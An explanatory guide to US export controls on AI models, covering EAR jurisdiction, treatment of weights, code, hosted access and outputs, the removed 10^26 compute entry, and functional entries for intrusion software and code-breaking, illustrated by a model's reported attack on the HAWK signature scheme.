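# When an AI model's new capabilities change its export control status, and how to repeat the dual-use assessment

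## What export control classification is and which parts of an AI model it covers

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to foreign countries or foreign people. Governments first applied them to weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, such as encryption software, advanced chips and some machine tools, which have civilian uses as well as military or other security-relevant ones. An AI model that finds flaws in computer code is dual-use because the same skill can help a defender repair a network or an attacker break into it.

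Export control classification means deciding which entry on a government's control list, if any, describes an item. The maker of a machine tool can usually do this from a specification sheet. This is harder for AI models because a developer can add abilities after release, through further training or by connecting the model to new tools, and often learns what the model can do only by testing it. A correct classification may therefore need to be reviewed months later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

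In the United States, the Treasury enforces sanctions against particular countries and people, the State Department licenses arms exports, and the Commerce Department oversees commercial items that could help to make or improve weapons (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 730.3, which the reference site CustomsMobile reproduces, the EAR cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones as well as dual-use items. Almost any capable general-purpose model is dual-use, so that label does little to determine whether a given transfer needs a licence, which depends on narrower questions.

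### One item through the US sequence

Suppose a US developer wants to send a customer in India a copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model.

The developer first has to determine whether the weights are "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over them. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items that contain US content or derive from US technology. Weights on a company's private servers in Virginia are clearly included. This status alone has little effect, because an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence for anything.

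The most important exclusion from export controls for AI is the one for published material. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and BIS lists posting it on a website open to everyone as one way to do this. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download and share can therefore generally expect them to leave BIS's jurisdiction, however capable the model is. Files that drive machines for making firearms, and some encryption software, stay under BIS's jurisdiction even when published. A hosted model, which people use over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers, does not obviously qualify as published, because even if millions of people use it, nobody outside the company can copy or share the weights.

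A related exclusion covers technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. If an organization later decides to keep the results proprietary or restricted, they become subject to the EAR. For example, a laboratory might rely on this exclusion while planning an open release, then withhold the weights because testing revealed a dangerous ability. That decision would bring the weights under the EAR even though the model had not changed.

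The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover the military articles and services on the US Munitions List. Items that the department controls exclusively are outside the EAR. A model that a contractor builds or adapts for a weapon system may fall under the State Department's regulations. A developer who is unsure can ask the department for a formal ruling on jurisdiction.

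If the weights are subject to the EAR, the developer checks them against the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for certain encryption software. The letter shows the type of item, with D for software and E for technology, which here means technical information. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is EAR99. BIS also uses the 0Y521 series to control items temporarily while it decides where they belong. BIS created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it effective 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Weights that match no other entry are now EAR99.

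If an entry had described the weights, the developer would next look up the destination. Every ECCN carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and BIS decides which of these require a licence for each country. The Wikipedia article *Export Administration Regulations* summarises the first of the EAR's general prohibitions as barring an export without a licence or exception when the item's reason for control applies to the destination's country group. The same item may therefore need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. EAR99 weights have no list-based licence requirement for export to India.

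EAR99 weights may still need a licence because of who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them. Cremean points out that US-origin items that appear nowhere on the list remain subject to end-user and end-use controls, though people tend to equate export controls with ECCNs. One of these controls is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. Others concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles, and military intelligence. Many depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so deliberately not asking is a poor defence. If the Indian customer turns out to be buying for a company on the Entity List, the weights may need a licence even though they remain EAR99.

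A licence exception may let a developer export without applying for a licence. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) mentions one for encryption software. Under it, a vendor could set up a cloud storefront abroad by sending certain software classified as 5D002 to non-government customers in all but five countries.

### Who makes the decision

The developer does all of this itself, which is known as self-classification, and no official has to approve the result. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) stated that the exporter must determine whether a licence is required and, if so, obtain it. It defined the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. That person is responsible for choosing the wrong entry and for the consequences.

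An exporter may ask BIS to classify an item or to give an advisory opinion on a planned activity. Neither is a finding that the item is subject to the EAR. An opinion also covers only the facts the applicant supplied, and BIS ended its 2009 letter by warning that any deviation from those facts could change the obligations. A ruling on a model as it stood in March therefore gives an AI developer little protection for a version that gained a new capability in September.

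### Weights, source code, know-how, hosted access and outputs

The simplest case is a file of model weights crossing a border. Foreign people can also read a model's code, hear how a team trained it, send it questions or receive its answers, and the EAR treat these cases differently.

BIS defines an "export" to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone conveys either of them in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes, but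 sending object code abroad is still an export.

**Weights** don't fit neatly into either of these categories. They are more like object code than a blueprint, since no one can read a model's abilities off billions of numbers. Yet BIS classified them under E, for technology, in the entry it has now removed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, likewise concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the view that the weights are the technology item itself. If weights are technology, a foreign engineer in California who inspects them receives a deemed export, which would not happen if the law treated them as object code. This distinction rarely matters while the weights are EAR99, but it matters a great deal once a list entry or a government letter imposes a licence requirement.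 A developer preparing for such a requirement would be wise to assume that weights are technology.

Sending unclassified software or technology to a server abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a standard that BIS specifies, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Giving someone a decryption key or password requires a licence if the giver knows the recipient will use it to obtain technology without a required licence.

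**Source code** is the least contentious of the five. Proprietary code for training or running a model is subject to the EAR, and showing it to a foreign colleague counts as a release, even if that colleague works in the next office. Much of the code that AI developers use is open source and therefore counts as published.

**Training know-how** is the knowledge of how to build the model, including the recipe for the data, the settings for a training run, and the fixes for its failures. It can count as technology even if nobody writes it down, so a conversation can be an export. Most of it is free of list-based controls because they cover only information "required" for a specific controlled item to reach its controlled performance or function. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes this condition as it appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement through which many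 states coordinate their lists. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they don't meet the condition, even when the finished model does. Training data are more likely to meet it when developers select and label them for a purpose, because the selection reflects what the model is for. The case is much clearer for a data set that a contractor curated for one weapon sensor than for a general crawl of the web. SIPRI also reports that states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", the related test for software, which leaves exporters of general-purpose models uncertain.

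Most customers use frontier models through **hosted access**, and three BIS letters have shaped its treatment. In the first, from January 2009, BIS told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The second, from January 2011, dealt with foreign staff. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, interpreted it to mean that employing foreign IT personnel does not make a cloud provider a deemed exporter. The firm also observed that the two letters together put the burden of compliance on the cloud user.

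AI companies could not rely much on those two letters alone, because the 2009 applicant rented out bare computing capacity and could not see what customers ran on it, whereas an AI developer supplies the program. The third letter, from November 2014, is closer to the AI case. A vendor wanted to let foreign customers use its software on a US server without downloading it, and BIS found no export of software because the customer sends data in and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), summarizing the letters for a law firm's blog, thought the third completed the explanation of how software companies could serve foreign customers from US servers without export authorization. BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included all three letters in May 2026.

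Under the letters, export controls can still apply to a hosted service in several ways. A provider that sends users software, or non-public instructions on how to use the service, may be exporting those. National Law Review warned that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's computer in the background to speed things up, which is also a transmission. BIS also held that a service outside the EAR's ordinary scope can still fall under section 744.6, which restricts what US persons may do to support weapons programmes. In 2009 that meant a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. A hosted model's capabilities therefore matter here even when its classification is not in question. The more a model can contribute to such work, the more likely the provider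 is to learn through its own misuse monitoring that its service would directly assist it.

On the ordinary reading, a person who chats with a model does not receive a release of it, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not reveal it. The best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and BIS still exempts object code from the deemed-export rule. That is a fair reading of the current text, though distillation may be much more practical than the analogy implies. In a June 2026 letter to the developer Anthropic, the Commerce Department took the opposite view of hosted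 access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this a departure from BIS's consistent position, and pointed to a bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. A developer can still start from the three letters but can no longer assume they settle the question.

**Individual outputs** are the least explored of the five. The user plainly receives the answer, so nobody disputes that there is a release, but it is unclear whether the answer is technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Rozenshtein has suggested that an output could qualify if it contains information necessary to develop an item the EAR control. This is compatible with BIS's 2014 statement that there "may be export of technology" even where no software moves. If this theory is right, a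 gain in capability changes what a provider exports without changing the status of the weights. A model that can only repeat published textbooks gives its users published information, which is outside the EAR, but if it can work out unpublished production details for a controlled item, its provider may be exporting technology through individual replies. No BIS ruling in the three cloud letters addresses a machine that generates the technical information itself.

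### A changed classification and a new licence requirement

A model's classification can change when a control list entry starts or stops describing it. A transfer can also come to require a licence while the model's classification stays the same. People often confuse the two, and an organization that monitors only the control list will miss the second.

An item's export control status can change because the customer's status changes or because the item itself does. A short passage in Part 734 on software licence keys covers both cases. If a customer buys software that needs no licence and BIS later adds the customer to the Entity List, BIS then requires a licence for further transfers of the software and of the keys that renew its use, even though the program and its ECCN are unchanged. A note to the passage adds that changing an item's features, or adding new ones, can affect how the exporter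 must classify it.

Computer chips are a current example on a larger scale. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the entry for model weights, created a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. (The rule uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order prescribes the term.) Morrison Foerster gives the cut-off as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity that BIS adds up across linked sites. The requirement also applies if a data centre's customers change later. If a data centre in a third country installed chips for local customers and took on a large Chinese client two years later, it would then need a licence for the chips it had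 already installed, even though their ECCN had not changed.

The removal of ECCN 4E091 moved some weights from a listed item to EAR99 overnight, although the models themselves had not changed. The end-use and end-user controls still applied. An EAR99 classification describes only the item, and whether a transfer needs a licence also depends on the recipient, purpose and date. The developer has to check again each time one of those changes.

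### How capability enters the rules

Rules that could catch an AI model use three kinds of test, and a gain in capability bears on each of them differently.

- A numeric threshold turns on a measurement such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so capability counts only as far as it moves with that number. The former entry for weights began at 10^26 operations, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that it spared open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best of them.
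- A functional entry describes what an item does or helps to make, as the entries for intrusion software and for code-breaking tools do, so a new ability can bring a model within the description even if its size and training compute stay the same.
- An end-use control or a government letter needs no technical line at all, and capability matters there because it makes a forbidden use more plausible or gives officials a reason to act against one company's model.

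BIS can also move from a letter to a published control. Mayer Brown suggests that once the agency has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish them as a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series. Developers could then test their own models against a written standard. At present, they have to infer the government's concerns from a letter addressed to someone else.

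## Thresholds set in training compute

ECCN 4E091 was the only entry BIS ever wrote for model weights on the US control list. BIS never enforced it, but its text is still useful as a detailed attempt to define a controlled AI model by a training compute threshold. BIS also had to decide how that threshold would apply to models that developers keep training after the first run.

### How the entry came and went

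BIS created the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the unpublished weights of the most advanced models to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and denial everywhere else. A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or those 18 places if they stored the weights securely. The rule also applied to weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on chips subject to US control. It placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

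Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced in the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it planned to repeal the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Its reasons were the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. Neither reason concerned whether training compute is a good measure of a model.

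Because a press release can't repeal a regulation, the entry remained law for the next 18 months, though nobody enforced it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed this on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had told GAO that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until Commerce finished a formal rulemaking. GAO added that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of weights to keep checking their transactions against the entry, since the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act.

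The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 removed the entry. A penalty for an earlier transfer now looks very unlikely, because BIS said in the same document that it had never enforced the 2025 rule. Still, a developer that sent weights above the limit abroad in June 2026 would be prudent to keep its compute records until June 2031.

### What counted towards 10^26

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as the model weights, and operations as the mathematical operations in pre-training, the long first run on general data, and in all later training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples. The count excluded data collection and curation and did not depend on the type of hardware.

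To show how to count, BIS used a single layer of a neural network in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has N parameters, passing one piece of data forward through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Training then works backward through the layer to find out how each parameter should change, which takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set with D pieces costs 6ND:

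training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Language models process text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 500 billion parameters takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^12 operations per token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13 = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or about 10^26.

The formula assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Many large models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for those N has to be the number of parameters each token uses, or the result will be far too high. BIS asked for the number of operations required for training, so the formula could estimate that number but not replace a developer's own records.

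### Crossing the limit through further training

People might round this example model's training compute to "about 10^26" operations, but it was one per cent below the limit, so the control entry did not cover the model's weights. Because BIS also counted later training, the developer had to keep adding any further compute to the total.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Within 4E091? |
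|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens | 9.9 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10^21 | 9.9003 × 10^25 | No |
| Further training on 400 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.002 × 10^26 | Yes |

Training compute measures how much training took place, not what the model learned from it. The fine-tuning run in the second row uses so little compute that the developer could repeat it more than 300 times before reaching the limit. Yet one such run, on well-chosen examples of software flaws, might change what the model can do far more than the 400 billion tokens of general text that took the model over the limit.

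BIS also anticipated some arguments that a modified model was a new and smaller item. For foreign-made weights, it specified in a note that the entry still covered a model after fine-tuning or quantization, which compresses weights by storing each number less precisely. However, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, data-centre operators that BIS had approved in advance could fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries without asking again if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

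### How open models moved the limit

BIS did not control published weights, and in January 2025 it judged that no open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. It saw little point in controlling closed models weaker than the best open one, since anyone wanting to misuse such a model could download the better one instead. A note to the entry therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. This meant the limit would rise as open models improved.

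Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then fall outside the entry, even though it used twice the headline figure of 10^26. The entry could have covered it a week earlier and stopped covering it because a competitor published the weights of its own model. BIS also specified that the number of operations needed to match the best open model should not fall when training methods improved, so the limit could only go up.

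BIS explained the exemption as one for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compared the operations used to train them, which is a flawed measure of power. BIS had itself observed that closed developers' proprietary advances let them get more capability from the same compute. A developer with better private methods might therefore use 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model clearly stronger than the open one and still qualify for the exemption.

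The entry had a separate exemption for models derived from published weights. It applied unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. For a 500-billion-parameter model, 2.5 × 10^25 operations corresponds to more than 8 trillion tokens of additional training, well beyond what most people would call fine-tuning.

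For example, a company might add 2.2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 and keep the result private. The total of 1.02 × 10^26 is over the limit, but the addition is small enough for the exemption under the wording of the entry. If the company had done all of the training itself, the weights would have been controlled. The document's explanatory text conflicts with the entry, however, because it put the allowance at 2 × 10^25, which this company has exceeded. The entry is the operative text, but a careful exporter would have asked BIS to confirm that the exemption applied.

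### Capability gains that the count missed

**Better training methods** are the most basic problem. If improved data and algorithms let a developer get the same result with a third of the compute, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train takes only 5 × 10^25, half the limit. Falling prices for using models are poor evidence of this effect, because a provider can cut its price by buying newer chips or accepting a smaller profit, and neither changes how many operations went into training.

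**Inference-time reasoning** means letting a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. The compute used to train a model to do this counts toward the threshold, but the extra compute used when it answers does not. A 500-billion-parameter model that generates 10 million tokens while searching for one software flaw performs about 10^19 operations, and it could do this every day for years without adding to its training compute.

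**Tools** do not add to the training compute count either, because connecting them leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer can connect a model to a debugger, a network scanner and a computer for testing the code it writes, and the combination may be able to break into systems that the model alone could only describe.

BIS made the most effort to close the gap for **distillation**, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A teacher model with 500 billion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, using another 2 × 10^24 operations. Under the entry, the developer had to count the operations used to generate the teacher's output if a single teacher's unpublished output accounted for more than ten per cent of the student's training operations.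 If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count everything that went into training the teacher. If that training took 2 × 10^26 operations, the student's total would be roughly twice the limit. If the teacher's weights were published, the total would be 3.2 × 10^24, about three per cent of the limit.

The rule made sense for a company distilling its own models. It would have worked less well for an outsider who bought access to someone else's model and trained on its outputs, because they usually wouldn't know how much compute the teacher model had used. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping the teacher's share to ten per cent or by publishing the data.

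The threshold could also restrict models unnecessarily. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations on a badly designed training run would have needed a licence to export the resulting model, even if it was mediocre.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that compute is a poor measure of danger. It points out that Chinese firms trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that US export rules allowed them to buy, and that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. It also describes a Chinese-origin data set for training a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. The military examples are good evidence that a small, specialised system can be a weapon, but weaker evidence against 4E091, which BIS aimed at general-purpose frontier models and never presented as a control on every military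 use of AI. The DeepSeek case is more relevant because it concerns how much a developer can achieve with limited hardware.

### Why BIS chose compute anyway

As BIS noted, companies set a compute budget before they start training, so they can tell months before release whether a model will cross a compute threshold. That lead time is very useful to a company that has to apply for a licence, arrange secure storage abroad or warn customers of a delay. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists.

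A training compute figure is also hard to dispute. A developer can calculate it from its training records, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips in the building and how long they ran. Capability test scores are much easier to dispute because they depend on how testers phrase the task, which tools they provide and how hard they try. A developer that wants a low score can put less effort into the test. Gupta and Reddie accept that regulators favour compute because it is measurable and fits the way agencies already license and audit physical goods.

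BIS based its choice on research showing that models perform better as developers increase parameters, data and compute. It qualified this finding, saying that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". That condition is reasonable when comparing two models that one company built in the same year by the same methods. It is much less reasonable over several years, which is how long export control entries tend to last. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and committed to considering them.

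Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with regularly updated tests of the abilities that matter for weapons. That would deal with most of the gains described above, but people would have to agree on the tests, keep them secret enough to be useful and run them on every serious candidate. The classified cyber threshold in the US executive order of June 2026 is one attempt to judge ability directly. An organization deciding when to repeat its own assessment can use a compute threshold to trigger testing, but a model that falls below the threshold may still need testing. A running total of training compute is still worth keeping because it takes little effort and the EU's AI Act also uses compute figures.

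### How many models exceed the limit

BIS intended the 10^26 threshold to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. A fixed threshold does not stay that selective for long. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in May 2025, projects that 10 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 will by 2030. These are forecasts based on trends in investment and computing power, so the 2026 figure is not a count of existing models.

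Developers often don't disclose enough for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute. In its work on models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI looked for models whose test scores matched those of models known to have used that much compute, and then estimated their compute. Outsiders therefore sometimes have to infer compute from capability, whereas BIS intended to infer capability from compute. The developer and an inspector with access to its records can determine the figure reliably, but anyone else's estimate can be quite uncertain.

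Only some of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a licence under 4E091, because it exempted open-weight models and closed models below the moving limit.

### What replaced the entry

The November 2026 rule contains no new compute limit for model weights, and further training that takes a model past 10^26 operations no longer affects its US classification.

Chips are still controlled by numerical thresholds. The rule's main new limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance for data centres that serve companies from China and the other listed places. One of the thresholds for BIS's strictest chip entry is 4,800 units per chip, so the limit equals 2,500 chips with that rating, or fewer faster ones. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so the purpose of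 the computing matters as well as the amount.

Operators of data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep serving those customers. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it excludes US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The limit may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites as issues for industry to raise. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

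The new limit is low compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer renting that much would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The further training in the table above, 1.2 × 10^24 operations on a model with 500 billion parameters, would take less than three weeks. A Chinese company could therefore download a strong open-weight model and substantially improve its abilities on rented chips without the data centre crossing the limit.

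## Control list entries defined by what software does or helps to make

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and its compute threshold from the US list on 19 November 2026, though older copies of the list still show the entry. Many remaining entries describe software by its function, or technology by the item it helps someone make, so a model could come to match one without getting larger. The entries closest to what frontier models can already do concern hacking tools and code-breaking.

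### Intrusion software

As of August 2026, ECCN 4D004 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy of the list, covers tools that a developer "specially designed" or modified to create, direct or deliver intrusion software. A law firm's summary, *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, defines intrusion software as software made or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's defences, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

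Entry 4D004 lists tools that produce exploits, deliver them or direct them once they are inside a system, but not the exploits themselves, which are the code that breaks in. A model that writes exploits on request does some of what the entry describes. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws, without help, in almost every piece of software its staff tried. The status of such a model depends on whether it was "specially designed" or modified for the uses the entry lists.

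The matching technology entry, 4E001, covers know-how for developing, producing or using 4D004 tools. It also covers know-how for developing intrusion software, so instructions for writing an exploit can be listed technology. Neither part of 4E001 applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". An engineer therefore doesn't need a licence under 4E001 to tell a foreign software maker how a model broke its product so that the maker can fix it. The exemption doesn't extend to 4D004, so it wouldn't cover sending the maker the tool that wrote the exploit.

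These exemptions exist because of objections to BIS's first proposal. The Wassenaar states agreed on the controls in 2013, and BIS (2015) proposed a US version that treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Commenters objected that the entries were too broad and could cripple legitimate security research. BIS explained in its October 2021 rule that the United States had dropped the proposal and gone back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In its final rule of May 2022, BIS kept the controls because these tools can be used for espionage or to disrupt networks.

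The national security controls on 4D004 require a licence for exports to nearly every country, but License Exception ACE, which covers cybersecurity exports, removes that requirement for many transfers. ACE is unavailable for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and Cuba, and section 740.22 of the EAR adds further conditions. The main work for a developer whose model moved into 4D004 would be checking each recipient against those conditions.

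### How "specially designed" and "required" work

BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "specially designed" with a two-step test. An item meets the first step if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in the control list entry. The second step excludes some of those items.

BIS illustrates the first step by comparing a garage door opener with an entry for devices that set off explosives electrically. Someone could use the opener's signal to trigger a charge, but the opener doesn't meet the first step because it has a short range and simple coding. A device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet it. A model that occasionally produces a working exploit is similar to the opener. One that reliably breaks into well-defended systems is closer to the second device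 in performance, although it has no feature as specific to its target as a blasting-cap signal. A gain in capability therefore makes the first step easier to meet.

The second step depends mainly on why the software was developed. Software is released if its developer made it as general-purpose software, with no knowledge that it was for use with a particular commodity or type of commodity. It is also released if the developer knew it would be used with both listed and unlisted items. A general-purpose model therefore usually stays outside entries such as 4D004, however good it becomes at the listed function.

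The developer can use these releases only if it proves that purpose with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans and contracts. A frontier developer should keep the training plans for each model, because an explanation written after an official asks will not count as proof. The releases may not fit AI well, since BIS's examples are parts for fighter jets and machine tools.

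Fine-tuning for one task undermines the general-purpose argument. Suppose a security company fine-tunes a general model on thousands of working exploits until the model can break into most office routers, then sells the weights to testers in Brazil. The new ability came directly from development, and the company's training plan and sales contracts show its purpose. 4D004 also covers software "modified" for the listed purpose. The releases only determine when an item is not "specially designed", so on their face they don't exclude modified software from the entry. If the tuned weights count as software, they probably belong in 4D004, while the original model keeps its old classification.

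Cases are harder to judge when a developer adds a large amount of hacking practice to otherwise general training. The general-purpose argument is still good if exploit-writing is one subject among hundreds. It is much weaker if the developer trained a separate version to reach a target score on break-ins and then released that version under the general model's name.

Entries for technology mostly use the word "required" instead, which covers only the portion of the technology peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. In BIS's example, a product is controlled at 400 MHz and above. Methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 or above, so only D and E are "required". For the router model, the general pre-training recipe resembles A, B and C, while the exploit data set and the method of scoring attempts resemble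 D and E. The company could therefore need a licence to explain those two to a foreign engineer, even if it can discuss everything else freely.

If the law treats weights themselves as technology, the developer has to compare them with 4E001 as well as 4D004. The word "required" may not limit all of 4E001, because it comes from the control list's General Technology Note, and the entry's paragraph on developing intrusion software doesn't refer to that note. But Mayer Brown points out that the underlying statute defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something. A general model's weights would have trouble meeting that test too, because people write exploits without any model.

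### Code-breaking and the HAWK attack

The entries for code-breaking are worded differently and give a general-purpose model less protection. 5A004 covers equipment "designed or modified to perform 'cryptanalytic functions'", meaning functions designed to defeat cryptography and obtain secrets such as passwords, keys or the original text. 5D002 covers software "performing or simulating the functions of" that equipment. This part of 5D002 does not use the term "specially designed", so the release for general-purpose software does not apply. Under a note to 5D002, BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity", not for any information it contains.

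A result from July 2026 is a good test of this wording. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who signed a message. HAWK was a candidate in a US competition for schemes that can withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

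HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security.

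The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model ran together in a harness, a program that gives a model tools and manages its tasks. They had access to the programming language Python, the mathematics software Sage and published papers. The person in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack itself fits the definition of a cryptanalytic function because it aims to recover a cryptographic key. This holds even though HAWK is used for signatures rather than secrecy. The entry for encryption products, 5A002, excludes signatures from the cryptography it covers, but 5A004 does not. 5A004 also does not depend on whether anyone uses the scheme. It is harder to determine which item performs the function.

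Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, for which a researcher built a dedicated scaffold, another program for directing the model's work. The two projects produced or used several different items:

| Item | Nearest entry | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the general model | 5D002 | Probably outside, with real doubt |
| General harness with Python and Sage | 5D002 | Outside |
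| Scaffold built to find attacks on AES | 5D002 | Arguable |
| Demonstration program for the HAWK attack | 5D002 | Matches, though publication may free it |
| Unpublished account of the HAWK attack | 5E002 | Matches, unless an exclusion applies |

The definition refers to functions "designed to" defeat cryptography, so it is better read as covering software that someone made for code-breaking. On that reading, 5D002 would include a version of the model fine-tuned to attack ciphers but not the general model. A literal reading would include the weights of any model that recovers keys, because it performs a listed function. But that reading would also cover Sage and Python, which did much of the calculation, and this would be absurd.

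The literal reading would also cover more than one company's model. The Hacker News (2026) reported results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers at Anthropic and several universities released the same month. Five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 full-strength ones. Anthropic said that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. This is a very large gain in a listed function, and 5D002 does not make clear how large a gain a general-purpose model can make before BIS would classify it differently, so a developer in this position has good reason to ask BIS for a classification.

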